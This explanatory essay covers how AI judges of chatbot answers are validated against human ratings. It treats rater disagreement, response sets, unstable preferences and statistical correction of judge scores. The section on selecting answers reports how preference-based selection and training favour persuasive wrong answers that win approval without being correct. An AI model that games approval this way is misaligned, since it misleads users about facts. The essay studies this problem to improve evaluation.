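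An **unclear instruction** can make a grader look careless. Some of the models in the study by Kasner and colleagues marked rounded figures as misleading. The guidelines should settle whether a forecast of 20 km/h misleads readers when the data has 19.6, and a grader can't be blamed for guessing. Unclear instructions may also explain many of the 17 human annotations with the wrong category, because categories such as "contradictory" and "incoherent" are easy to confuse. Detailed guidelines do help. When the researchers removed them from the prompt, the match between Llama 3.3's annotations and their own fell from 0.20 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. If the instruction was unclear, the item shouldn't count for or against the judge or the rater until people have graded it again under a clearer one.

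**Real differences of view** are the disagreements that remain after the other causes have been dealt with, and discussion can help identify them. The two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues agreed on 75.7% of examples at first and on 93.2% after discussion. Most of their differences must have been slips or misreadings, unless one expert persuaded the other without being right. The remaining 6.8% are candidates for the last row of the table. Declaring one grader right on such an item would add noise to w, because w is defined on the assumption that one of the two graders is wrong.

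## What if there is no single right verdict?

Adjudication works when a fact or a clear instruction can decide a dispute between raters. On questions of taste, tone, harm and value, a majority vote shows only which view is more common. For example, raters disagreed about which of two chatbot answers was better when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer went through things to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. A reviewer with more time couldn't settle the matter, because neither side had necessarily made a mistake.

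### Why raters split

The necklace example comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined two datasets of people's comparisons between pairs of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Even after the researchers excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters favoured different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

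The researchers then examined samples of these split pairs to find what caused the splits. A split can have more than one cause, and the table leaves out some of the rarer ones.

| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
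| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors explain a minority of the disagreements between raters. The percentages are rough, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of just under 0.6). But length, layout and ambiguity come up far too often for carelessness to be the main explanation.

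A judge that recognized such splits would name a winner less often. Zhang and colleagues gave a model judge the ArenaHard prompt and found that it named a winner in 73.8% of the split MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed. When most raters had called a pair a tie, it named a winner only 42.6% of the time. The judge therefore often detected when people saw little difference between two answers, but not when they saw a big difference and disagreed about which answer was better. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often for split pairs (57.3%) than for pairs on which raters agreed (64.6%).

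When one answer complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, the researchers found six ambiguous prompts to which one model had replied with a question, and that model lost five of the six comparisons. But a developer may have decided that a chatbot should refuse whenever a reasonable person might object, or should ask a question when a request is ambiguous. Such scores penalize the developer's policy without showing that anything is wrong with it.

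### How a forced choice can pick the wrong judge

Most rating tasks make people choose one verdict even if they find two reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with a "response set", in which raters mark every verdict they find reasonable. The difference matters because a person and an AI judge may both accept the same two verdicts as reasonable but pick different ones when they have to choose.

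Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot's replies are condescending and tests two judges on 100 of them. To keep the example simple, all the raters think alike.

| Replies | Raters | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | only "no" is reasonable | only "no" | only "no" |
| 30 | both are reasonable, choose "no" | both, chooses "yes" | only "no" |
| 15 | only "yes" is reasonable | only "yes" | only "yes" |
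| 5 | only "yes" is reasonable | only "yes" | only "no" |

When everyone must choose one verdict, Judge Y agrees with the raters on 95 replies and Judge X on 70, so the evaluator picks Y. When everyone lists all the reasonable verdicts, X matches the raters on all 100 replies and Y on only 65. Picking Y has serious consequences if the developer wants to hold back every reply that a reasonable reader could find condescending. Judge Y finds 15 of the 50 replies the raters would hold back, while Judge X finds all 50.

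The evaluator can't discover this from the forced choices. The raters said "no" 80 times, and they would have done the same if all 80 replies had been plainly fine, in which case Y would be the better judge. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes the missing information with a single number:

β = P("yes" is also reasonable | the rater chose "no").

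For the raters in the example, β is 30/80, or 0.375. For Judge X it is 0, because its verdict is "yes" whenever "yes" is reasonable. β also varies widely among real judges. The researchers asked models for both kinds of rating on the fluency of summaries, and estimated values of β from 0.1 to 0.53.

The researchers tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They chose judges by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well each judge filtered out unwanted answers and estimated how common a property was. In the published version, which used nine commercial models, judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing response sets. In the earlier version, one measure of agreement favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo for rating fluency, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased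 estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

The 31% figure is a worst case, and on some tasks both methods picked the same judge. The human half of the comparison is also partly hypothetical, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers worked out the response sets under different values of β, using the range they had seen in the models and assuming a single β for all the items in a task. The experiment did not measure how often real raters would mark two verdicts as reasonable.

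The remedy takes fairly little extra work. An evaluator can add a "could be either" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If the forced choices already exist, the evaluator can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample and use that sample to estimate β. In the experiments, doing this with 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. However, listing every reasonable verdict may take raters more effort per item.

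### Ratings with no stable view behind them

Using a response set still assumes that the rater has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue of the ratings developers use to train chatbots. They borrow two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion, perhaps given to be cooperative. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important, so rewording the question can change the answer.

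In PRISM, a dataset of conversations scored from 1 to 100, one rater saw the same exchange three times. The user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, and the rater scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, since such a plain greeting gives no reason for a strong view. In another case, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

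Of 44 cases in which a rater had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart, 25 were classified as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These cases were selected for inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common either is among ratings in general. A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of the effect of wording. In 281 comparisons, the same person rated the harm of two prompts with equivalent meanings on a 100-point scale. The ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These comparisons involved only three pairs of prompts, so the percentages may not apply to other prompts.

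The less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A judge that agreed with the remaining raters would be marked wrong on each of those prompts if it were validated against the original labels.

The 18.6% shows that many of these labels depend on who is on the panel, so a lead of a few points in agreement with them is a weak reason to prefer one judge to another. It doesn't show that the new labels are better. Removing raters at random would also change some close votes. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward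 model.

Unstable ratings can still reflect a weak but real preference that a judge can learn, which is a good reason not to dismiss them altogether. Suppose a rater chooses answer A over answer B 75% of the time, depending on mood and context. Two of this rater's own verdicts would match only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a judge that always chooses A would match 75% of the verdicts, and the majority of nine independent verdicts would favour A about 95% of the time. If the rater instead has no real preference (a true non-attitude), they choose A half the time and every judge scores 50%, however many verdicts the evaluator collects.

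Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference of this kind can be defensible, but they worry that the same 75% could result from something the judge shouldn't learn, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first. An evaluator can separate these cases by repeating some items unchanged and others with the answers in reverse order or the wording altered. The researchers also point out that consistent raters may not be answering the intended question. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both will pass every repeat test.

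### Consensus among judges

When human labels are this unstable, one option is to rely on a panel of AI judges that agree with one another. A literature review in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) finds that, on subjective questions, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as much as people agree with each other. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. They had five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, score 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people had scored each answer. The table shows the average correlation between the scores of two graders.

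| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On task quality, meaning whether the answer met requirements that a grader could verify, judges agreed with people 88% as much as two people agreed with each other. On the other two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the figures were only 58% and 66%, although the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. The judges evidently shared a standard that the people did not. The difference may not be purely a matter of taste, since graders can check many hallucinations, and either side may have missed some.

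The method of comparison explains at least part of the conflict with the optimistic view. An average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to match. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of all three people, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519. This is higher than the human figure of 0.474, but only because the two people behind that figure had a harder target to match. Zheng and colleagues rely on the same effect to explain how GPT-4 could agree with raters more than the raters agreed with each other.

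Adding judges to a panel doesn't solve the problem, because their average moves towards the standard they already share. After fine-tuning, three judges used as wide a range of scores as people did on a separate set of health questions, but their average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

Judges also disagree with each other, often because they weigh the qualities of an answer differently. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models chose between answers and separately compared them on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. Two judges that chose different winners still agreed, on average, 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given attribute. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 rated one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight rated the other more insightful.

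That average counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same verdict in both orders, and it covers many easily seen attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about which answer was more factually accurate. An evaluator should check whether judges disagree about the facts before dismissing their dispute as a difference in taste.

### Contradictory repeats of a human evaluation

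Agreement among judges may be more useful for checking whether a human evaluation went wrong. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines three published evaluations, each repeated twice by other teams. In every case, one repeat closely matched the original and the other contradicted it. Huidrom and Belz gave nearly the same task to 12 groups of language models to see which result the models would support.

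On coherence, informativeness, coverage and repetition, the models' scores were close to those from the original evaluation and the repeat that matched it. For the informativeness of meeting summaries, nine groups of models had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with the original scores, but only −0.15 to 0.06 with scores from the repeat that contradicted them. On the coherence of basketball reports, a template-filling system came last in the original evaluation, in one repeat and with both groups of models, but first in the other repeat. The result for grammaticality was less clear, because the models' scores correlated weakly but positively with the repeat that the other evaluations contradicted.

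Huidrom and Belz suggest that some of the contradictory results may come from data-processing mistakes. A near-zero correlation could mean that scores were attached to the wrong items, and a strongly negative one could mean that someone accidentally reversed the scale. These would be factual mistakes, which rechecking the data could confirm. The models' agreement with the original evaluation is a good reason to recheck, but it isn't proof. The correlations rest on only three to seven systems in each evaluation, and an unusual panel of raters might have had different tastes. The models could then have agreed with the original because their scores reflected its raters' preferences.

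### Four possible targets

An evaluator who accepts that a question has no single right verdict still has to decide what the judge should report, and that choice determines how to score the judge.

| Target | What the judge outputs | Example for a contested pair |
|---|---|---|
| The majority | One verdict | "A" |
| The distribution of views | A share for each verdict | "A 55%, B 40%, tie 5%" |
| A named group | A verdict, or shares, for that group | "B, for people new to the subject" |
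| The defensible verdicts | Every verdict that is reasonable | "A or B" |

**The majority verdict** is enough when a developer has to choose one default and the outvoted side loses little. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a joke is offensive, because it treats a vote of 51 to 49 the same as a vote of 99 to 1. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on items where raters mostly agree. This avoids penalizing a chatbot for following a reasonable policy, but the resulting score doesn't measure how the chatbot handles contested requests.

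**A distribution** keeps the size of the minority. An evaluator can score it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the share of people who give verdict v and q(v) is the judge's prediction. If people split 60 to 40, a judge that predicts 50 to 50 scores 0.02, and one that predicts 99 to 1 scores 1.18, where lower is better. The confident judge has the majority right but is almost certain that the minority doesn't exist. Guerdan and colleagues found that this measure often worked best when only forced choices were available.

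Reward models can produce distributions too. Zhang and colleagues trained one to give each answer a mean score and a variance instead of a single number, so the gap between two answers also has a distribution. They count a gap within 0.5 of zero as a tie and a gap of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. If the average gap is zero and its standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of people will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 31% will strongly prefer A and another 31% will strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give the two answers equal scores in both cases.

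The researchers measured how well each model could tell pairs that divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The new ones scored between 0.58 and 0.65, with little or no loss in predicting which answer people preferred. They are better at detecting disagreement, but still far from reliable. Testing a distribution also takes many raters, because four raters chosen at random from an evenly divided population will still be unanimous one time in eight.

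Predicting the verdict of **a named group** makes sense when an answer is for particular people, such as licensed radiologists or the users of a service in one country. The judge then needs the group's name or some of its verdicts. Cao and colleagues offer a way to use such verdicts, which keeps a judge's comparisons on the 87 attributes but learns new weights for the attributes from reference labels. This raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels from each source, it worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges they tested. Their labels came from 17 datasets, not from defined groups of people, so the method is still untested on a real group. The weights did differ between datasets. Preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another. A group can be as small as one user, which raises the question of when a judge should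 predict approval at all.

**The defensible verdicts** suit a developer who wants to know whether reasonable people could accept an answer, regardless of which verdict is most popular. The scoring has to penalize a judge for listing too many verdicts as well as too few. On the 100 replies above, a judge that always listed both "yes" and "no" would never omit a reasonable verdict, but it would match the raters' response sets on only 30. Someone also has to decide how many raters must support a verdict for it to count as defensible. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cut-off as a policy decision, so a filter for harmful replies might act when 10% of raters consider "harmful" a reasonable verdict, while another use might require half.

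When a question has a right answer, counting raters can't determine which verdicts are defensible. A judge that lists the defensible verdicts on which answer to the disease question is correct should list only B, no matter how many people voted for A.

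## When is predicting approval the right goal?

Predicting approval is the right goal when an evaluator wants to know people's verdict. If a company asks which of two greetings its customers will prefer, their preference is the correct answer. The same applies to predicting what a particular person would choose, or whether readers would believe a wrong answer. Human verdicts are the right reference labels for these questions, and a judge with more knowledge than the people it is predicting may predict them less accurately.

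### What a group will like

A business may simply want a judge to grade its chatbot's replies the way its own annotators would. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this using FairBotBench, a collection of conversations between shoppers and chatbots. Three annotators had scored each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, with 5 always the best score. The researchers used 9,615 replies for training and 1,941 for testing.

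They left the models unchanged and trained a "soft prompt", a set of 32 lists of numbers that a model processes as if they were extra words at the start of its prompt. Training adjusts the numbers until the model gives the annotators' average score. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa but also accounts for how far apart two scores are. The table shows the toxicity results for Llama 3.1 8B.

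| What the model received | Alpha |
|---|---|
| A short description of the scale | −0.54 |
| The same, with its scores reversed afterwards | 0.39 |
| The annotators' own guideline | 0.64 |
| The short description and a soft prompt | 0.75 |

Llama had partly reversed the scale, so much of its disagreement with the annotators had little to do with toxicity. Soft prompts worked better than the short description for all four models on all three qualities. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra were given only the short description, so the fact that a tuned Qwen model with 9 billion parameters agreed with the annotators more than they did mostly shows how much having information about the annotators' policy helps.

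The tuned toxicity judges also improved on a separate dataset, so they had learned more than the habits of these annotators. Janusko and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish knowledge of the task from imitation of the annotators. A shop that wants its policy applied consistently doesn't need that distinction. The distinction would matter if a customer complained of discrimination, because the shop would then need to know whether the replies were biased, and three annotators could have missed bias.

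### How one person would choose

A group's average verdict may suit few of its members. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked chatbots separately for 115 active Chatbot Arena users and found that the overall ranking did not reflect most of these users' preferences.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the choices of 32 trained annotators. Each annotator compared 100 pairs of replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could answer "neutral", which produced 4,200 verdicts in total. The annotators then watched recordings of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud. For each person and task, the researchers held back 60 verdicts for a model to predict and gave it up to eight examples from the other 40. The model first predicted whether the person would have a preference, and then which reply they would prefer.

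| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three verdicts | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Four models without examples, average | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| The same models with examples, average of all settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The last row shows the setting the researchers recommend after trying 64 settings, so its result is probably somewhat better than it would be on new data. On the items where the researchers could compare them, examples from the annotator whose judgments were being predicted gave 2.8 points more accuracy on harmlessness and 4.4 more on helpfulness than other annotators' examples. The spoken explanations helped most, while records of clicks and reading time usually made predictions worse.

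PersonaJudge still did not reliably beat a program that always gives each person's own most frequent verdict. When annotators disagreed with the majority, PersonaJudge predicted their verdict 37% of the time on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. Random choice would score 33% on those items, and always predicting the majority verdict would score zero. People who often disagreed with the majority were also harder to predict, though they would gain most from a judge tailored to them.

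Nobody knows how much better a predictor could do, because He and colleagues did not ask the annotators to judge the same pairs again later. If people often contradict themselves on such pairs, 58% could be close to the best a predictor could do.

A developer can't avoid this work by asking an ordinary judge whether an answer is well personalized. In *APM* (2026), a judge gave a large Qwen model personalization scores 16% to 30% higher than those of a small one, although neither model had any information about the user. Telling the large model to write as if it knew the user well raised one score by 369%.

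### Whether people would be taken in

Suppose a developer wants to know how many readers would believe the 90% answer to the disease question. The developer needs a judge that predicts readers' mistakes. A judge that calculates the correct answer, 8.3%, and rejects the 90% answer doesn't show how many readers would believe it.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* measures whether a model's written justification helps raters tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Raters first see only the question and the final answer, and say whether the answer is correct. Separately, raters see the justification as well. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict on it was right. The score is

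v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP),

where each v is the share of one group that raters judge correctly once they have the justification. FP, for example, stands for wrong answers that raters had accepted without one. Guessing gives 0.5. A judge that was always right would find every model's justifications equally helpful, since it would catch every error whatever the justification said.

The researchers wanted to use cheap models as raters, so they compared three of them with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition math problems. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without. They had no scratch paper and at most four minutes per answer.

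| | Answer only, instant verdict | Answer only, after reasoning | With justification, instant verdict | With justification, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' kappa with students | 0.065 | 0.481 | 0.501 | 0.488 |
| Models' accuracy | 55.0% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 90.8% |

The students were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. The first column looks worse than it should because the researchers chose the 40 items so that instant verdicts on the answer alone were wrong for half of them.

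For answers with a justification, the researchers chose the instant verdicts, which were less accurate but agreed slightly more with the students. The difference in kappa is tiny, but the instant verdicts also seem to share some of the students' mistakes, which is another reason to prefer them for predicting approval. Half the answers were correct. If the models' mistakes were unrelated to the students', both would be right on 0.848 × 0.809 of the items and both wrong on 0.152 × 0.191, so they would agree on 71.5%. If each accepted about half the answers, kappa would then be 0.43, but the actual figure was 0.50. For the more accurate verdicts given after reasoning, the same calculation gives 0.50 and the actual figure was 0.49, so those verdicts show no sign of shared mistakes.

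Most of the agreement therefore comes from both groups usually being right, and 40 problems are too few to tell how well the models predict which errors fool people. This makes the researchers' main results limited evidence about human readers. On school mathematics problems, the model raters caught 71.7% of one model's hardest wrong answers (the FP group) before that model was trained on preferences and 60.2% afterwards. More accurate models also tended to write justifications that helped less in spotting their errors.

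Other attempts to predict what people will believe have gone badly. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. They paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful one and asked eight models to answer as the person who had posted. The models' agreement with the posters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Replies with more words like "certainly" were somewhat more likely to persuade people, but the models' verdicts showed no such effect. A judge that missed this effect would underestimate how many people a confident wrong answer will convince.

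In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two people rated the trustworthiness of 180 generated texts. The texts a judge had accepted as trustworthy received an average rating of 3.24, compared with 2.95 for those it had rejected. The two raters disagreed a good deal with each other, which limits how well any judge could have predicted their ratings.

A simulation can look human and still be a poor prediction of what people do. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that annotators took 164 of 196 faulty programs written by models in the style of students for real student work. The annotators also rated the models' programs as more plausible than the real ones (4.27 against 3.78). But the models mostly made textbook mistakes, while the students' mistakes were more varied. To test a judge meant to predict human error, an evaluator has to compare its predictions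 with errors that people actually made.

### The argument from human authority

Some people would go further and have judges predict approval in general. Their best argument is that people have the authority to decide what serves them. If a user wants a two-line answer and a judge scores a two-page answer higher, it is hard to see why the score should override the user's preference.

When a developer says that its judge assesses which answer is "really" better, the judge may be applying the developer's own opinions about tone, risk or politics, built in through a prompt or training data. Raters at least bring opinions from outside the company. Anyone can also check a prediction of approval by asking the people concerned, whereas there may be no agreed way to test which of two poems is better.

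These are good reasons to defer to people about values, but not about facts. The 70 raters who chose the 90% answer can decide that they like short answers, but their preference doesn't change how many healthy people test positive. Most of them presumably chose it because they thought it was true, and would be annoyed to learn otherwise. Someone who respects what they want would give them the correct answer, so their authority over values is a reason not to follow their vote here.

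The worry about developers' opinions is also weaker on factual questions, because anyone who distrusts the developer can repeat the count of 9 in 108. Predicting approval doesn't remove the developer's influence either, because somebody still chooses the raters, writes their instructions and decides how much time they get. A successful test shows that the judge predicts these raters well, which doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether the answers are true.

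Whether people approve of something can also depend on how long they spend judging it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, give the example of a student looking for video lectures. A site can recommend lectures that people click on and like, but clicks and likes are mostly quick reactions. The student would be better served by the verdict of someone who had tracked down the lecturer's sources, since a lecture can seem useful at first and turn out to be full of errors. Both verdicts are human approval, so deciding to defer to people doesn't settle which one an AI judge should predict.

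### Approval after time and information

One compromise is for the AI judge to predict what raters would say if they were informed and had enough time. This keeps people as the authority without holding them to their first impressions. It also allows for differences in taste, because two well-informed people can still want different things.

Nobody has observed most of these verdicts, so Evans and colleagues made the problem testable by recording how the same person's judgment changes with time. In one task, people gave the probability that a comparison of two quantities was true, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They answered within 15 seconds, then could revise their answer for another 60 seconds, and then for 180 more. In the other task, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, with 30, 90 and 360 seconds and a search engine. More than 800 people gave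 about 25,000 judgments. The researchers aimed to predict a person's slow judgments from a few other slow ones and many fast ones, which cost far less to collect.

The researchers concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had expected, and real differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. People could also finish early, so some judgments counted as slow may have taken 30 seconds. The design is still good, but the algorithms date from 2018, so we can learn little from them about what current models could do.

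An evaluator could use it to check a judge that claims to predict informed approval:

1. Write down the conditions in advance, including who the raters are, how long they have, and which sources and tools they can use.
2. Have the judge predict their verdicts on a large set of items.
3. Draw a random sample, have real raters judge it quickly, and then give them the full conditions.
4. Score the judge against the final verdicts, with a separate score for items on which raters changed their minds.

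The separate score matters because first impressions are often right. If raters change their minds on 20% of items, a judge that perfectly predicts their first impressions will match 80% of the final verdicts but be wrong on every item where they changed their minds. Checking takes a lot of work, but an evaluator needs only a sample. At five hours an item, 100 items take 500 hours, which is reasonable for a judge that will grade millions of answers.

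This test works only where it's possible to arrange conditions that let people reach a better verdict. It can't check predictions about what they would say after ten years of study. Extra material can also mislead people, and the students in *Justified or Just Convincing?* were slightly less accurate with a justification than without one. One proposal is to give the raters an AI assistant. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the research group that worked with Evans, connects the problem to training fast systems on human judgments made with more and more help. In the version described in *Recent AI safety work*, the person approving a system's actions can use that system's own help, so their approval is only as trustworthy as that help.

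Someone also has to define "informed." If raters must know every relevant fact, they know the count in the disease question, and informed approval is the same as correctness. The evaluator might as well test for correctness directly, which takes less work. Informed approval is most useful for comparing answers that are all factually acceptable, such as B and the clearer C, because the remaining question is how well each one serves the reader.

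### Why selecting answers needs a stricter target

A judge can predict approval perfectly and still be unsafe to use for choosing answers. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question, 60 right and 40 wrong. Between 60% and 90% of raters would approve of each right answer. Most of the wrong ones would do worse, but two are so persuasive that 95% would approve. A judge that predicts all these rates correctly is excellent for forecasting how users will react, and the two persuasive wrong answers barely affect the average approval rate. But if a developer uses the same judge to pick the best answer, it will always pick one of those two wrong answers.

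Selecting the highest-scoring answers picks out the few whose approval most exceeds their merit. Training on the judge's choices then makes such answers more common. This is how Wen and colleagues' models could gain approval while barely becoming more correct, and why a Llama 4 variant tuned for votes was a poor guide to the model Meta released.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, kept a reward model trained on preferences but added separate checks:

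reward = λ × preference score + Σ wᵢ × checkᵢ

One check looks for factual differences between two answers and gathers evidence on them. The other writes and runs short programs to test requirements such as a word limit. A model selects which checks each request needs. λ and every weight wᵢ were set to 1.

The researchers tested this on the chat pairs in RM-Bench's hard setting, where the right answer is plain and the wrong one more elaborate. Six ordinary reward models chose the right answer only 20% to 35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the checks raised one model's accuracy from 34.6% to 60.2%. A chatbot trained on the combined system's choices also did better on several benchmarks than one trained on that reward model's choices alone. The factual check relied mostly on GPT-4o mini's stored knowledge, and adding web search slightly lowered scores on the factual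 benchmarks.

If preference scores are added to the results of correctness checks, a well-liked answer can still make up for a failed check when the preference scores vary enough. When an error would be serious, a developer can instead discard answers that fail and use predicted approval to choose among the rest. This will also discard some right answers, because the checks are imperfect. A person should first review the discarded answers with high predicted approval, since these are either good answers that a check wrongly rejected or errors that users would be likely to believe.

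## How can a judge be tested when the reference labels are wrong?

A judge that accepts 70% of a chatbot's answers has probably accepted some wrong ones and rejected some correct ones. An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each mistake can correct the 70% figure. But the evaluator has to work out those error rates from reference labels, so mistakes in the labels affect the corrected figure too.

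### Correcting a judge's score

Let q₁ be the rate at which a judge accepts correct answers, q₀ the rate at which it rejects wrong ones, and p the share of all answers it accepts. If θ is the share of answers that are really correct, then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term covers the correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second covers the wrong answers that it accepts. Solving for θ gives

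θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With p = 0.70, q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.60, the corrected share is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. If 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 540 of them and 160 of the 400 wrong answers. That is 700 of 1,000, which matches p.

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges and points out that, without the correction, a judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. The judge in the example overrates any chatbot that is correct less than 80% of the time and underrates any that is correct more often. It also halves the differences between chatbots. If a chatbot improved from 60% correct to 70%, the judge's acceptance rate would rise only from 70% to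 75%.

Ordinary error bars don't account for the judge's mistakes. If a judge accepts 700 of 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 73%, which excludes the true share of 60%. In simulations with a slightly better judge, Lee and colleagues found that such intervals almost never contained the true share, except at a few values of that share where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. Intervals built around the corrected figure contained the true share about 95% of the time.

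The corrected intervals are wide because the evaluator also has to estimate q₀ and q₁. Suppose the evaluator has labels known to be right for 200 randomly chosen answers and uses them to measure the judge's error rates. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected figure in the example would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Ignoring the judge and counting the correct answers among those 200 would give a margin of only 7 points.

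Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be to be worth using. A judge that is equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones must get at least about 85% of each right. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

Unlike a direct count, the correction can be reused for a new chatbot, even if its share of correct answers differs from that of the chatbot used to measure the judge, provided that q₀ and q₁ stay the same. That condition can easily fail. Wen and colleagues' raters rejected far fewer wrong answers once training had made the model more persuasive, and a judge's q₀ could fall in the same way. If the error rates depend on something visible, such as the length of an answer, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping answers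 by that feature and measuring and correcting each group separately.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the two rates on a small set of trusted labels and uses them in a statistical test with a controlled rate of false positives. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes them in a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate.

### What rater labels recover

Lee and colleagues define a correct answer as one that people judge to be correct. Under that definition, raters can't be wrong, and the corrected figure estimates how many answers they would approve.

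Suppose raters look at the same 1,000 answers and accept 90% of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. They approve 540 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, for a total of 740. Suppose also that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes, both among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. The table shows the judge's measured error rates against each set of labels.

| Labels | q₁ | q₀ | Corrected share |
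|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer key | 90.0% | 60.0% | 60% |
| Raters | 76.5% | 48.5% | 74% |

The judge's verdicts are identical in both rows. With the raters' labels, the correction moves the score from 70% to 74%, further from the truth. Collecting more of these labels would only make the evaluator more certain of 74%.

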